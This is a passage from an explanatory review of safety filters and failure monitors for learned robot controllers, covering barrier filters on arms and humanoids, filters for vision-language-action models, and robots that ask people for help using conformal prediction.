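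These results are encouraging, but neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The value filter missed some dangers, and a check like the simulation filter's normally blocks some safe actions along with unsafe ones. The experiments therefore show that imperfect filters can work well, which the theorem does not prove. The researchers also chose the value filter's safety threshold by comparing scores and violations at several settings, which may make its results look better than they should. A simulated car is also much easier to predict than a real one with worn tyres on a dusty floor.

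### Over-cautious filters and wrong models

An over-cautious filter blocks some safe actions. If it is otherwise correct, the policy still learns safely and can approach the best score that the filter permits, but this may be well below the best safe score. The barrier filter with α = 2 is over-cautious because it reduces 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s when the cart could still stop. If the cart's job is to fetch boxes from 5 cm in front of the wall, training cannot recover the extra 0.6 s that the filter adds to each approach. A filter that kept the cart at least 10 cm from the wall would make the job impossible.

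A filter with a wrong model is more dangerous because it may allow unsafe actions, and then even the theorem's safety guarantee fails. Training can make this worse because the highest rewards often come from operating close to the limit, and an algorithm that tries millions of actions may find unsafe ones that the filter allows. A correct model can also become wrong as the brakes wear, which violates the assumption that the environment follows fixed rules.

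Designers can allow for model errors with wider margins, but these block more safe actions. When designers rely on the theorem, much of the system's performance therefore depends on the filter rather than the policy. A company that wants a faster cart may gain more from measuring the cart's brakes accurately than from training the policy for longer.

### When the policy and the filter work against each other

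Engineers often add a filter to a policy they trained without one. Suppose the policy drives a cart along a corridor 10 cm from the wall, and the filter requires 20 cm. The filter steers the cart away and the policy steers it back, so the cart weaves, much as a hard switch made it accelerate and brake repeatedly in front of the wall. Hsu and colleagues call this rapid switching chatter and attribute it to policies that keep choosing actions that would leave the safe set.

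A barrier filter reduces the jerks because it changes the command gradually, but it can leave the robot stuck. Suppose a pillar stands between a robot and its goal, and the policy always steers straight for the goal. The filter removes the motion towards the pillar. Since the command includes no sideways motion, the robot stops in front of the pillar and stays there. Control engineers call this an undesired equilibrium, and *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several papers on the problem.

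Training with the filter in place can solve both problems. If getting stuck or weaving lowers the reward, the policy learns to steer round the pillar or keep further from the wall. But if weaving doesn't slow the robot and the reward doesn't account for wear or discomfort, even the best policy under the theorem may weave.

### A filter for an arm and a humanoid

Retraining is not always practical, particularly when a policy comes from another laboratory or the limits change after training. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (July 2026), Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues therefore added a barrier filter to already trained policies. The filter limits the position, speed and torque of each joint and prevents parts of the robot from hitting each other.

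The filter chooses joint accelerations because all these limits then become simple bounds that a quadratic program can handle together. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q_max, the position rule is

q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q),

where q̇ is the joint's speed and q̈ its acceleration. The designer sets λ, which determines how late the joint may brake, and ζ, which is at least 1 and makes the approach gentler as it increases. Suppose λ is 10 per second, ζ is 1 and the joint is turning towards its limit at 0.5 rad/s. At 0.2 rad from the limit, the right-hand side is zero, so the joint may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 0.1 rad, it has to slow down at 2.5 rad/s² or more.

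The researchers tried two definitions of the nearest permitted action. One version of the filter stays as close as possible to the torques the policy requested, and the other stays as close as possible to the accelerations those torques should produce. The two versions act identically when the requested torques would not violate any limit.

They first tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, using a publicly available control policy trained without safety limits. The arm moved back and forth between two points 20 cm apart. The filter did not measurably change the arm's path beyond the policy's normal variation, and statistical tests put any extra deviation below 0.5 mm. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and the robot shut itself down. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit.

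The Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, was a harder test. Its walking policy had already learned to respect some limits, because training attempts could end early when it broke them. The real robot's mass also differed by more than 8 kg from the manufacturer's model. The researchers corrected part of this error and used the robot's sensors to estimate forces that the model did not explain. Each version ran for about a minute on the real robot, with these results:

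| Violations per second | Policy alone | Filter, nearest torque | Filter, nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The nearest-torque version reduced violations by 92 per cent, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque-limit violations. A simple cap on each motor's torque might have achieved most of this, but the hardware test did not include one for comparison. Joint speed violations fell only slightly with one version and rose with the other. In simulation, where the model matched the robot, both versions eliminated all violations.

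Muraccioli and colleagues also calculate how far a model error can push a joint past its speed limit. If the error causes at most δ of unexpected acceleration, a joint that starts within the limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. With an error of 5 rad/s² and λ = 10 per second, the maximum excess is 0.5 rad/s. An engineer could set the limit 0.5 rad/s lower, but would first need a reliable figure for δ, which is hard to get when a foot strikes the ground.

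The filter used less than 15 per cent of the available computing time on the humanoid. The researchers measured its effect on walking only in simulation, with 200 trials for each controller. They ended a trial when the robot fell, broke a safety limit or reached 60 s. At high commanded speeds, the policy alone lasted a median of 2.6 s, and every trial ended in a joint or collision violation. With the filter, the robot lasted about 3 s and always ended by falling. When the researchers ignored violations, the policy alone lasted about as long as it did with the filter, so the filter seems to have protected the joints without improving the robot's balance.

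On uneven ground, every controller lasted about 10 to 11 s. The filter sometimes found no acceleration that satisfied all its limits. It then either damped the joints or returned control to the policy with a cap on torque, and the filter's guarantee covers neither response. None of the filter's limits required the robot to stay upright.

### Drivers with a filter in simulated racing

A person can also take the place of the task policy, as in the Guardrails flights. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. The participants drove a powerful car around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower one. Leaving the track or hitting the other car counted as a failure.

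The researchers compared two filters based on the same learned value function, V, which took more than three weeks to train. One was an ordinary reachability filter that switched to the fallback at the last moment. The other, which they call human-centred, used V as a barrier and allowed it to fall by at most 30 per cent per step (from 1 m to 0.7 m, for example), with 30 steps a second. This filter compared 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback's, and chose the one closest to the driver's action that kept V within this limit. Arrows on the screen showed how either filter was changing the steering, throttle or brakes.

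The two filter groups had 29 people each, and the group without a filter had 25. All three groups had similar driving experience. Everyone drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with their assigned filter, if they had one, and then alone for another five. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups only that they might receive help, so that believing they had an assistant would affect each group equally.

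The human-centred filter brought failures close to zero, significantly fewer than without a filter. The improvement came mainly from keeping the car on the track, as the difference in collisions was not statistically significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in failures. Neither could guarantee safety, because both used a neural network to judge it. The researchers first let the human-centred filter search all possible actions, but this was not safe enough because of errors in the learned value function. Mixing in the fallback's action made the filter safer.

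The filters differed more in how they felt to drive with. The human-centred filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter, but its average correction was much smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale. Drivers using it reported a significantly stronger sense of control and a smoother drive. Drivers seem to have minded frequent small corrections less than occasional large ones.

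Drivers without a filter reported the strongest sense of control on average, but the difference between them and the human-centred group was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude from this that their filter does not compromise a driver's control. However, with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of perceived control. The participants also came from a university and used a simulator that did not move, so they could not feel a sudden correction as they would in a real car.

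Average lap times suggested another possible drawback. Both filter groups were fastest in the middle session and slowed down when they drove alone again, while the group without a filter kept improving. In the last session, the filter groups were slightly slower than the unfiltered group, but the difference was not significant, and ten minutes is a short time in which to become dependent on a filter. Still, drivers who practise with a filter may not learn where to brake, much as training behind a filter doesn't teach a policy to avoid the actions that the filter corrects.

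## Robot arms driven by vision-language-action models

The delivery cart's filter was easy to design because engineers could measure where the wall was. An arm told to clear a table works among cups, cartons and bottles that nobody has measured. The bowl it must pick up in one task may be an obstacle in the next, so a filter for such an arm first has to determine what the arm must not hit.

Many of these arms run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. Researchers who build filters for them mostly test with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model.

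### From an instruction to a motion

Suppose the instruction is "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet". π0.5 encodes the instruction and the images from two cameras, one beside the table and one on the wrist, as a list of numbers. A second part of the network starts with random numbers and uses that encoding to refine them, in ten steps, into a series of actions. Each action is a small change in the gripper's position and angle, plus a command to open or close it.

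The robot carries out several actions before the model processes new images. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), the robot carried out ten actions per set of images, at 20 actions per second, so it relied on each set for half a second. An object moving at 50 mm/s travels 25 mm in that time.

Developers train vision-language-action models mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the training algorithm adjusts the network until its actions resemble theirs. The training objective measures only this resemblance and has no terms for distance, force or forbidden regions. The model works best in situations like those in its demonstrations, but a monitor cannot check this as a limit. As Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLPSA*, the model also receives no map of the free space around the arm.

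Adding a warning to the instruction does not reliably keep a robot arm within safe limits. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report that an explicit constraint in the instruction can have little effect on the model's actions. They suggest that a model may ignore safety wording of a kind that was absent from its training data.

### One action through a safety layer

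*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that puts a barrier filter between the vision-language-action model and the motors without retraining the model. At the start of a task, a separate vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, receives the instruction and a picture of the table. The system prompts it to name the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton". Because it has the instruction, it can leave out a bowl that the arm has to touch.

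Another network finds the carton in the image and draws a box around it. Depth cameras measure the distance to the surface at each pixel in the box, which gives a 3D cloud of points. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's centre, keeps the largest cluster among the rest, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. A second ellipsoid, with a fixed size of 12 by 24 by 22 cm, encloses the gripper.

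To measure the gap, the software places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid so that they touch at one point, and calculates the distance h from the plane to the carton's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids and they cannot overlap. The software keeps tilting the plane towards the position where h is largest, because a badly placed plane would make the filter block safe movements.

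This h is the control barrier function, with α set to 10 per second. As with the cart, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the model's output.

Suppose the gap h is 1 cm and the model's action would move the gripper towards the carton at 0.2 m/s and upwards, parallel to the plane, at 0.1 m/s. The gripper may approach at no more than 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 m/s, so the filter halves the speed towards the carton and leaves the upward motion alone. With 20 actions per second, the gripper advances 5 mm before the next check, which is half the gap. If h were 2 cm or more, the filter would leave the action unchanged. The calculation takes 0.36 ms, about a fiftieth of the time the model needs to produce its actions.

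### Collisions and success with AEGIS

To test the system, Hu and colleagues added everyday obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The resulting benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 32 scenarios with 50 runs each. The obstacle stands near the target object in half of the scenarios and blocks the path in the other half. A collision does not end a run, so the robot can knock over a bottle and still complete its task.

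π0.5 alone had a collision in 82.9 per cent of runs and completed the task in 57.8 per cent. With AEGIS, there were collisions in 31.1 per cent of runs, and the arm completed 67.5 per cent of tasks. A detour might be expected to cost some successes, but without the filter, toppled obstacles often hid or blocked the target. The longest tasks, which chain several goals together, were an exception. Success on these fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

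AEGIS and π0.5 were also compared on a real arm in two tasks, each with two levels of difficulty. π0.5 hit the obstacles, while AEGIS steered round them. The comparison is a video without collision or success rates, so it shows that AEGIS can work on hardware but not how often it does.

### What the proof assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the two ellipsoids enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The argument is the same as for the cart. But no theorem guarantees that the first model will name the right object, that the detector will find it or that the cameras will see enough of it, and the ellipsoid may not enclose the carton if any of these steps fails. Cleaning up the points can also break the assumption, because the farthest fifth, which is discarded, may include the spout of a teapot as well as stray background. The researchers attribute most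 of the remaining collisions to errors of this kind, which resemble a registration error in knee surgery.

AEGIS would leave gaps in protection even with perfect perception. It guards only the gripper, so the forearm can knock a glass off the table. It avoids only one object, so if that object is a carton, a bottle next to it has no protection. It also measures the obstacle only at the start, so if someone moves the carton, the arm will keep avoiding the carton's old position.

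### Protecting the whole arm

Wilkinson and colleagues do not ask which object is the obstacle. Their filter treats everything the sensors detect as an obstacle, except the robot itself and the objects the task requires it to touch. On their real robot, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras fill a three-dimensional grid whose cells are either free or occupied. The software then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

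∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The designer chooses f, which must be negative. For example, in one dimension, with two walls 1 m apart and f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance from one wall in metres. It is zero at both walls and reaches 0.25 in the middle. In three dimensions, the same equation gives one smooth barrier function for a whole cluttered table, whatever the shapes of the objects.

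The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. It also enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between these points, so the parts of the arm between them cannot touch anything either. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around the held object. A grid of 1 cm cells over the whole workspace would take 262 ms to process, too slow for moving obstacles. The software therefore uses 3 cm cells overall and 1 cm cells near the task, which takes 8.5 ms.

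They compared their whole-arm filter with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, using their own rules for counting collisions and supplying AEGIS with the correct obstacle. Collisions occurred in 76.9 per cent of runs with π0.5 alone, 27.0 per cent with AEGIS and 8.8 per cent with the whole-arm filter. Without the points around held objects, the whole-arm filter's collision rate was 23.3 per cent.

The two filters were much closer in safe success, the share of runs that finish the task without a collision. AEGIS reached 54.4 per cent and the whole-arm filter 52.1 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The whole-arm filter's extra protection mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks. With it, 39 per cent of runs ended with no collision and no completed task, compared with 19 per cent for AEGIS and 5 per cent for π0.5 alone. In some of these runs, the model kept reaching for an object that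 the filter prevented it from touching.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm, using π0.5 trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl on a clear table. On a cluttered table, the model alone completed the task but hit several objects. With the filter, it completed the task without hitting any. In another trial, the filtered arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. These trials show that the filter can work but don't measure how often it does. The researchers state that their guarantee holds only if the sensors never underestimate an obstacle, and that an obstacle can move too fast for the sensors to follow or the arm to avoid.

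### Hazards that move

Agarwal extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. To follow a moving hazard, the software tracks a patch of pixels on it and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid every quarter of a second, which takes much less computation than detecting the hazard again. In simulations with five patterns of movement and a stationary hazard, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of runs, and safe success rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent. A collision here means any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 mm. The share of runs in which the arm touched the hazard fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent.

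One set of tests shows how much of the remaining risk comes from perception. The hazard moved 300 mm away from its starting point and stopped:

| Filter's information about the hazard | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position measured once, at the start | 30.3% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and movement from the simulator | 18.4% |

Perfect perception would therefore not have prevented most of the collisions that still occurred with tracking. The formal guarantee also assumes a stationary hazard, continuous checks and an exact model of the arm's movement. In practice, the filter checks at intervals, approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper does, and does not protect the elbow or upper arm. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the arm carries out the model's original command. Stopping would usually be safer, because the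 arm is already in a difficult position when this happens.

Agarwal also reports results from a small real arm on four tasks, each run four times with the filter and four times without it. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. The arm completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it, a difference too small to interpret.

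A filter that follows every object must also know which one the arm is supposed to touch, and this can change halfway through a task. Models like π0.5 contain many attention heads, small units that weight some parts of an image more than others. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a few heads whose weights concentrate on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads one of these heads at every step, exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles. Reading the head takes 0.8 ms, and the complete filter takes 49 ms, just within the 50 ms between actions.

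Park and colleagues added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move into the arm's way for a second and a half. Across its four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in an average of 76 per cent of runs with π0.5 alone, 71 per cent with a filter that measured the obstacle only at the start, and 27 per cent with KNOWS. Safe success averaged 21, 26 and 56 per cent respectively. All the tests were simulations, and KNOWS guards only the gripper. The researchers describe its barrier as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate. Unlike Agarwal's filter, KNOWS stops the arm when it finds no safe command.

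Using the model's own attention makes the filter fast but less independent. If the model misreads the instruction and moves the arm toward a wine glass, the attention head may mark the glass as the target, and the filter would let the arm hit it. When no object stands out, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, which helps when the model is uncertain but not when it is confidently wrong. A separate vision model also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with those of the model driving the arm.

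### Hazards without a simple shape

Whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag bends, which an ellipsoid or a grid of occupied cells can't describe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, therefore learned this safety limit from images that people had labelled as safe or failed. One network, the world model, compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A second network approximates the value function of a reachability filter in this latent space.

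Earlier filters of this type switched to a fallback at the last moment, which prevented spills but often stopped the robot from lifting the bag at all. A gentler filter has to tell slightly risky actions from very risky ones, and yes-or-no labels made this difficult. The learned safety margin jumped from safe to failed, so nearly all actions looked equally good until it was almost too late. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes in the margin during training, which produced a gradual scale from the same labels. They also trained the value function on the task policy's own actions, because a network trained only on cautious actions gave inaccurate values for other actions.

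In operation, the filter samples thousands of possible actions. It picks the one closest to the policy's choice that keeps a set share, such as 85 per cent, of the best available safety score. The researchers tested each method in 60 trials on a real arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles:

| | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 0% | 38% |
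| Last-moment switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The researchers trained the image-driven policy for this task alone and deliberately included some unsafe demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to a general vision-language-action model. The method offers no formal guarantee because the latent state, the predictions and the value function are all learned.

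### Limits stated in words

A filter trained to prevent spills has to be retrained for any other rule. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that receives the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", along with the camera images. They tested it in simulation on controllers written for each task. When the arm had to move a block to a goal area, the filter reduced the share of runs with collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 per cent, but it also reduced the success rate from 100 to 40 per cent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62 to 6 per cent.

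The filter did better with rules about which coloured block to pick up next. With three blocks, the arm followed the stated order in 80 per cent of runs. Without the filter it never did, because the researchers had set up each scene so that the controller would reach for the wrong block first.

The researchers tested whether the filter responded to the rule's wording by putting two objects in the block-moving scene, naming one in the rule, and steering the arm towards each in turn. The arm touched the named object in 26 per cent of runs and the other in 74 per cent. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so the wording made much less difference. Better vision alone might not solve the problem, because in the original block-moving task, a version of the filter that received exact object positions from the simulator also had collisions in 46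 per cent of runs.

A vision-language model could check each image for violations of the rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models on 500 images. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 56 per cent of the violations and 95 per cent of the safe images. Two others detected no violations. These models may be useful for labelling training data, but a monitor that misses 44 per cent of violations cannot be the only protection.

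### Training the model to respect limits

Developers can also train the model itself to avoid collisions, which adds no sensors or computation during operation. SafeVLA, a system from 2025, does this with reinforcement learning. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, explain that it generates many unsafe and nearly unsafe situations for the model to learn from. Methods of this type usually look for the policy π that maximises

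J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_R is the expected total reward for the task, J_C is the expected total cost of unsafe events, and d is the limit on that cost. A common solution is to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d). Training raises the penalty λ while J_C is above d and lowers it while J_C is below d. The designer therefore sets an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing a penalty as in the delivery cart example.

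Such an average can also hide accidents that all happen in one place. A policy can meet a budget of 0.05 collisions per run while colliding once in every run in one kitchen out of twenty, if it never collides in the others. In a kitchen unlike any in training, nothing limits how far the policy may exceed the budget. Wilkinson and colleagues cite LIBERO-Safety, a 2026 benchmark, as evidence that models trained among obstacles become less safe when the layout changes or the obstacles have unfamiliar shapes. Hu and colleagues add that retraining takes a lot of computing and that safe demonstrations on real robots are expensive to collect.

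All of these critics build filters, and neither group compared its filter with a constraint-trained model on the same tasks, so their experiments do not show which approach would prevent more collisions. The two approaches can also work together. As Agarwal notes, training can make a model's usual behavior safer, while a filter can account for a hazard that someone points out only when the robot is in use.

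Software could also apply the barrier inside the model while it generates an action. π0.5 refines random numbers into an action in ten steps, so the software could push each intermediate result towards a safe action, and the later steps could adapt the rest of the movement to the detour. Papers by Agarwal and by Huang and colleagues cite systems that build constraints into action generation. Unlike a filter on the finished action, this method requires access to the model's internal calculations. Both methods depend equally on measuring the obstacle correctly.

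### When corrections lead to unfamiliar situations

Filters differ much more in how many collisions they prevent than in how many tasks the arm finishes safely. These are the results for π0.5 on SafeLIBERO's stationary obstacles:

| Filter and source of the figures | Collisions, model alone | Collisions, filtered | Safe success, model alone | Safe success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Wilkinson and colleagues | 77% | 27% | 18% | 54% |
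| Whole arm, Wilkinson and colleagues | 77% | 9% | 18% | 52% |
| Five ellipsoids, Agarwal | 83% | 27% | 15% | 52% |
| KNOWS, Park and colleagues | 82% | 27% | 16% | 57% |

The studies count collisions and successes differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But every filter roughly triples the share of runs that succeed safely, though never to much more than half. Many of the remaining runs are safe but unfinished. Hu and colleagues noticed that their filter sometimes lifted the arm higher above the table than it had been in almost any demonstration. The model then behaved erratically and did not bring the arm back to the target.

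A policy trained by reinforcement learning can adapt to the filter's corrections if it trains with the filter in place. A model trained by imitation learns only from demonstrations, which usually follow the direct route. One remedy is for the filter to brake the arm along its planned path rather than divert it, so that the arm stays in positions similar to those in the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues object that braking cannot get the arm past an obstacle on the path.

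They change the demonstrations instead. In one version, people complete the task with nothing in the way but vary their routes, such as by curving or going further to the left or right. In the other, an obstacle blocks the direct route and people demonstrate several ways past it, such as over the top or round either side. The total number of demonstrations stays the same. The filter runs only when the trained model controls the robot.

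For example, suppose an arm can move through three regions: the direct route, the space to its left and the space above it. All the ordinary demonstrations follow the direct route, but a filtered arm spends 40 per cent of its time there and 30 per cent in each of the other regions. The differences between these shares are 60, 30 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 120. If half of the demonstrations are divided equally between the other two regions, the demonstrations' shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the differences add up to 20 points.

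Huang and colleagues prove a general form of this result. If the new demonstrations resemble filtered operation more closely than the ordinary ones do, adding any number of them brings the training data closer to filtered operation. The proof assumes that the filtered arm's behaviour stays fixed, but a retrained model will move differently and trigger different corrections. The proof also covers only where the arm goes, so tests are needed to determine whether it completes more tasks.

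The researchers did this on a real arm with two vision-language-action models. They report a safe success rate of 90 per cent in the best case, compared with 0 per cent for nominal policies, and consistently better results than with ordinary demonstrations. Demonstrations with obstacles prepare the model most directly for the filter's corrections, but the people recording them have to know the likely hazards. Demonstrations of varied routes across an empty table don't require this knowledge, so they are more practical for a robot that will work in unfamiliar places.

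## Robots that notice they may fail and ask for help

Varied demonstrations let a robot arm handle more situations, but not all of them. The arm may avoid every obstacle and still grasp at the wrong place or repeat a failed movement. Engineers can add a monitor that estimates whether the task policy is about to fail. If failure looks likely, the robot can stop, correct its movement or ask a person for help.

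### A score for each action

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built such a monitor for an arm that had learned by imitation to pick up objects. It rates each proposed action from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- Visibility measures how well the target object stays within the camera's view. The score falls as the object nears the edge of the image.
- Recognisability measures how closely the camera image resembles those in the demonstrations.
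- Graspability measures how close the action would bring the gripper to a good grasp on the object.

The gripper hides the object from the camera just before it closes, so low visibility is normal at that point. A small neural network therefore adjusts the weights of the three scores (visibility, recognisability and graspability) as the task proceeds. The result is the sum of the weighted scores minus a threshold, and a negative result counts as unsafe. For example, if visibility is 0, recognisability 0.5, graspability 0.9 and the threshold 0.5, equal weights give −0.03, while weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.23. In the researchers' tests, the monitor recognised all of the successful runs with learned weights and none of them with equal weights.

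The arm can score well now and still fail two seconds later. A second network therefore estimates Q, the lowest score the arm will get before the task ends if it takes the proposed action and then follows its policy. If the coming scores are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, Q is −0.1 (leaving out a small discount for later steps). Unlike the value function of a reachability filter, Q describes what happens if the arm keeps following its policy. A negative Q therefore predicts that the policy will fail, although a different action might still succeed.

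To learn Q, the researchers needed many examples of failure, which are slow and risky to collect on a real arm. They took 100 photographs of the workspace and used them to build a three-dimensional simulation, which took about 20 minutes in all. They ran the policy in this simulation about 500 times per task while moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30° and adding random noise. About 40 per cent of the runs failed.

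### Recovery and results

Recovery starts when Q falls below zero. The software changes the action in steps of 0.05, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative. If Q is still negative after ten steps, the arm halts.

Suppose Q is −0.1. If Q rises by 0.8 per unit of change in the action, each step adds 0.04, and three steps raise Q above zero. If it rises by only 0.036 per unit, ten steps add just 0.018, leaving Q negative, and the arm halts. The researchers measured average slopes of roughly 0.8 with special training terms and 0.036 without them. The terms make Q smooth and let it fall steadily as an action departs from the demonstrated one.

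The researchers tested the system on two tasks, picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and moving an object into a bowl:

| Task | Trials per condition | Success, policy alone | Success with TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet, simulation | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Bowl, simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Sweet, real arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Bowl, real arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The arm needed less than one recovery per trial on average, which suggests that many failures began with a small error that was easy to correct. But some of the figures cannot be exact, since 25.0 per cent of 50 trials would be 12.5 successes. The policy alone also failed about twice as often in these tests as in the training runs, possibly because the tests included unusual starting positions. Recoveries would help less with a policy that usually succeeds. Even with 50 successes in 50 trials, the true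 failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

### Why an empirical safe set is weaker than a proof

Ahmed and Begum call the states and actions for which Q is at least zero an empirical safe set. TAIL-Safe's neural network inferred this set from about 500 simulated runs per task. The simulation modelled contact slightly too favourably, and predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality. The delivery cart's safe set, by contrast, follows from its braking, so the proof covers every distance and speed, including combinations that nobody has tried.

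If someone moves an object further than it moved in training, Q becomes unreliable, and so does recovery, which uses Q to choose the direction of the correction. The researchers describe that direction as a heuristic because they have no model of how the arm and the object will respond.

None of the three criteria measures force or the distance to a person. A positive Q means the arm will probably pick up the sweet, but the arm might still hit someone's hand on the way. An arm that works near people would still need the separation or force limits of a factory robot.

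In one demonstration, a person remotely steered the arm outside the empirical safe set. The system locked the person's control device and moved the arm back. This is useful if the person has made a mistake, but if Q is wrong, it takes control away from the only one who could correct the error.

### Asking for help with a calibrated error rate

TAIL-Safe cannot resolve an unclear instruction, because only the person who gave it knows what they meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that addresses this problem for robots whose plans come from a large language model.

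Suppose the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model generates four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability. These probabilities are unreliable by themselves, because language models can give a wrong option a high probability. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the model's performance on tasks with known answers.

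Suppose engineers want the robot to keep the right option at least 90 per cent of the time, and they have 20 calibration tasks for which people have marked the right option. The score for each task is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. The engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate which one to use:

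(20 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19.

If the 19th smallest score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. In the new task, the model assigns 0.45 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl, 0.15 and 0.05 to two other steps, and almost zero to the fifth option. Only the two bowls reach 0.28, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl had 0.80, only that option would remain and the robot would go ahead.

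The 19th smallest score works because, if a new task resembles the 20 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 21st among all 21 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 19th smallest calibration score is therefore 19/21, or 90.5 per cent. Using the 18th would give only 85.7 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure is an average over the sets of 20 tasks the engineers might have collected. About one set in ten would produce a threshold that keeps the right option less than 82 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99 per cent of calibration sets. Labelling the tasks took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

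Tasks with several steps need a different score. If a robot keeps the right option 90 per cent of the time at each of five independent steps, it keeps all five only 59 per cent of the time. KnowNo scores the whole task by its worst step. If the right options at three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold based on these scores covers the entire sequence.

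### What the guarantee assumes

If the robot keeps the right option and the person chooses it, the robot has the right plan, so the share of completed tasks should be at least the target. This holds even with a poor language model, but the robot has to ask for help more often. With a target of 85 per cent, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87 per cent of kitchen tasks with each of two language models. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5.

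The guarantee's main assumption is that new tasks come from the same mixture as the calibration tasks. A threshold calibrated in an office kitchen may be wrong in a hospital, and the calculation would not reveal the error. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the robot can carry out the plan. The last assumption failed in the kitchen tests, where the real robot had the right plan in 87 per cent of tasks but completed only 76 per cent, below the target.

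The guarantee also treats all failures alike, so putting the wrong bowl on a shelf counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity.

### Asking a question or handing over the arm

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of requests for help and to drop some of KnowNo's assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model so that a single option remains more often after calibration, and reports substantially fewer requests than other retraining methods. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), another survey, describes Ask Before You Act, a 2025 system that uses the uncertainty in a vision-language-action model's output to decide when to ask for a correction.

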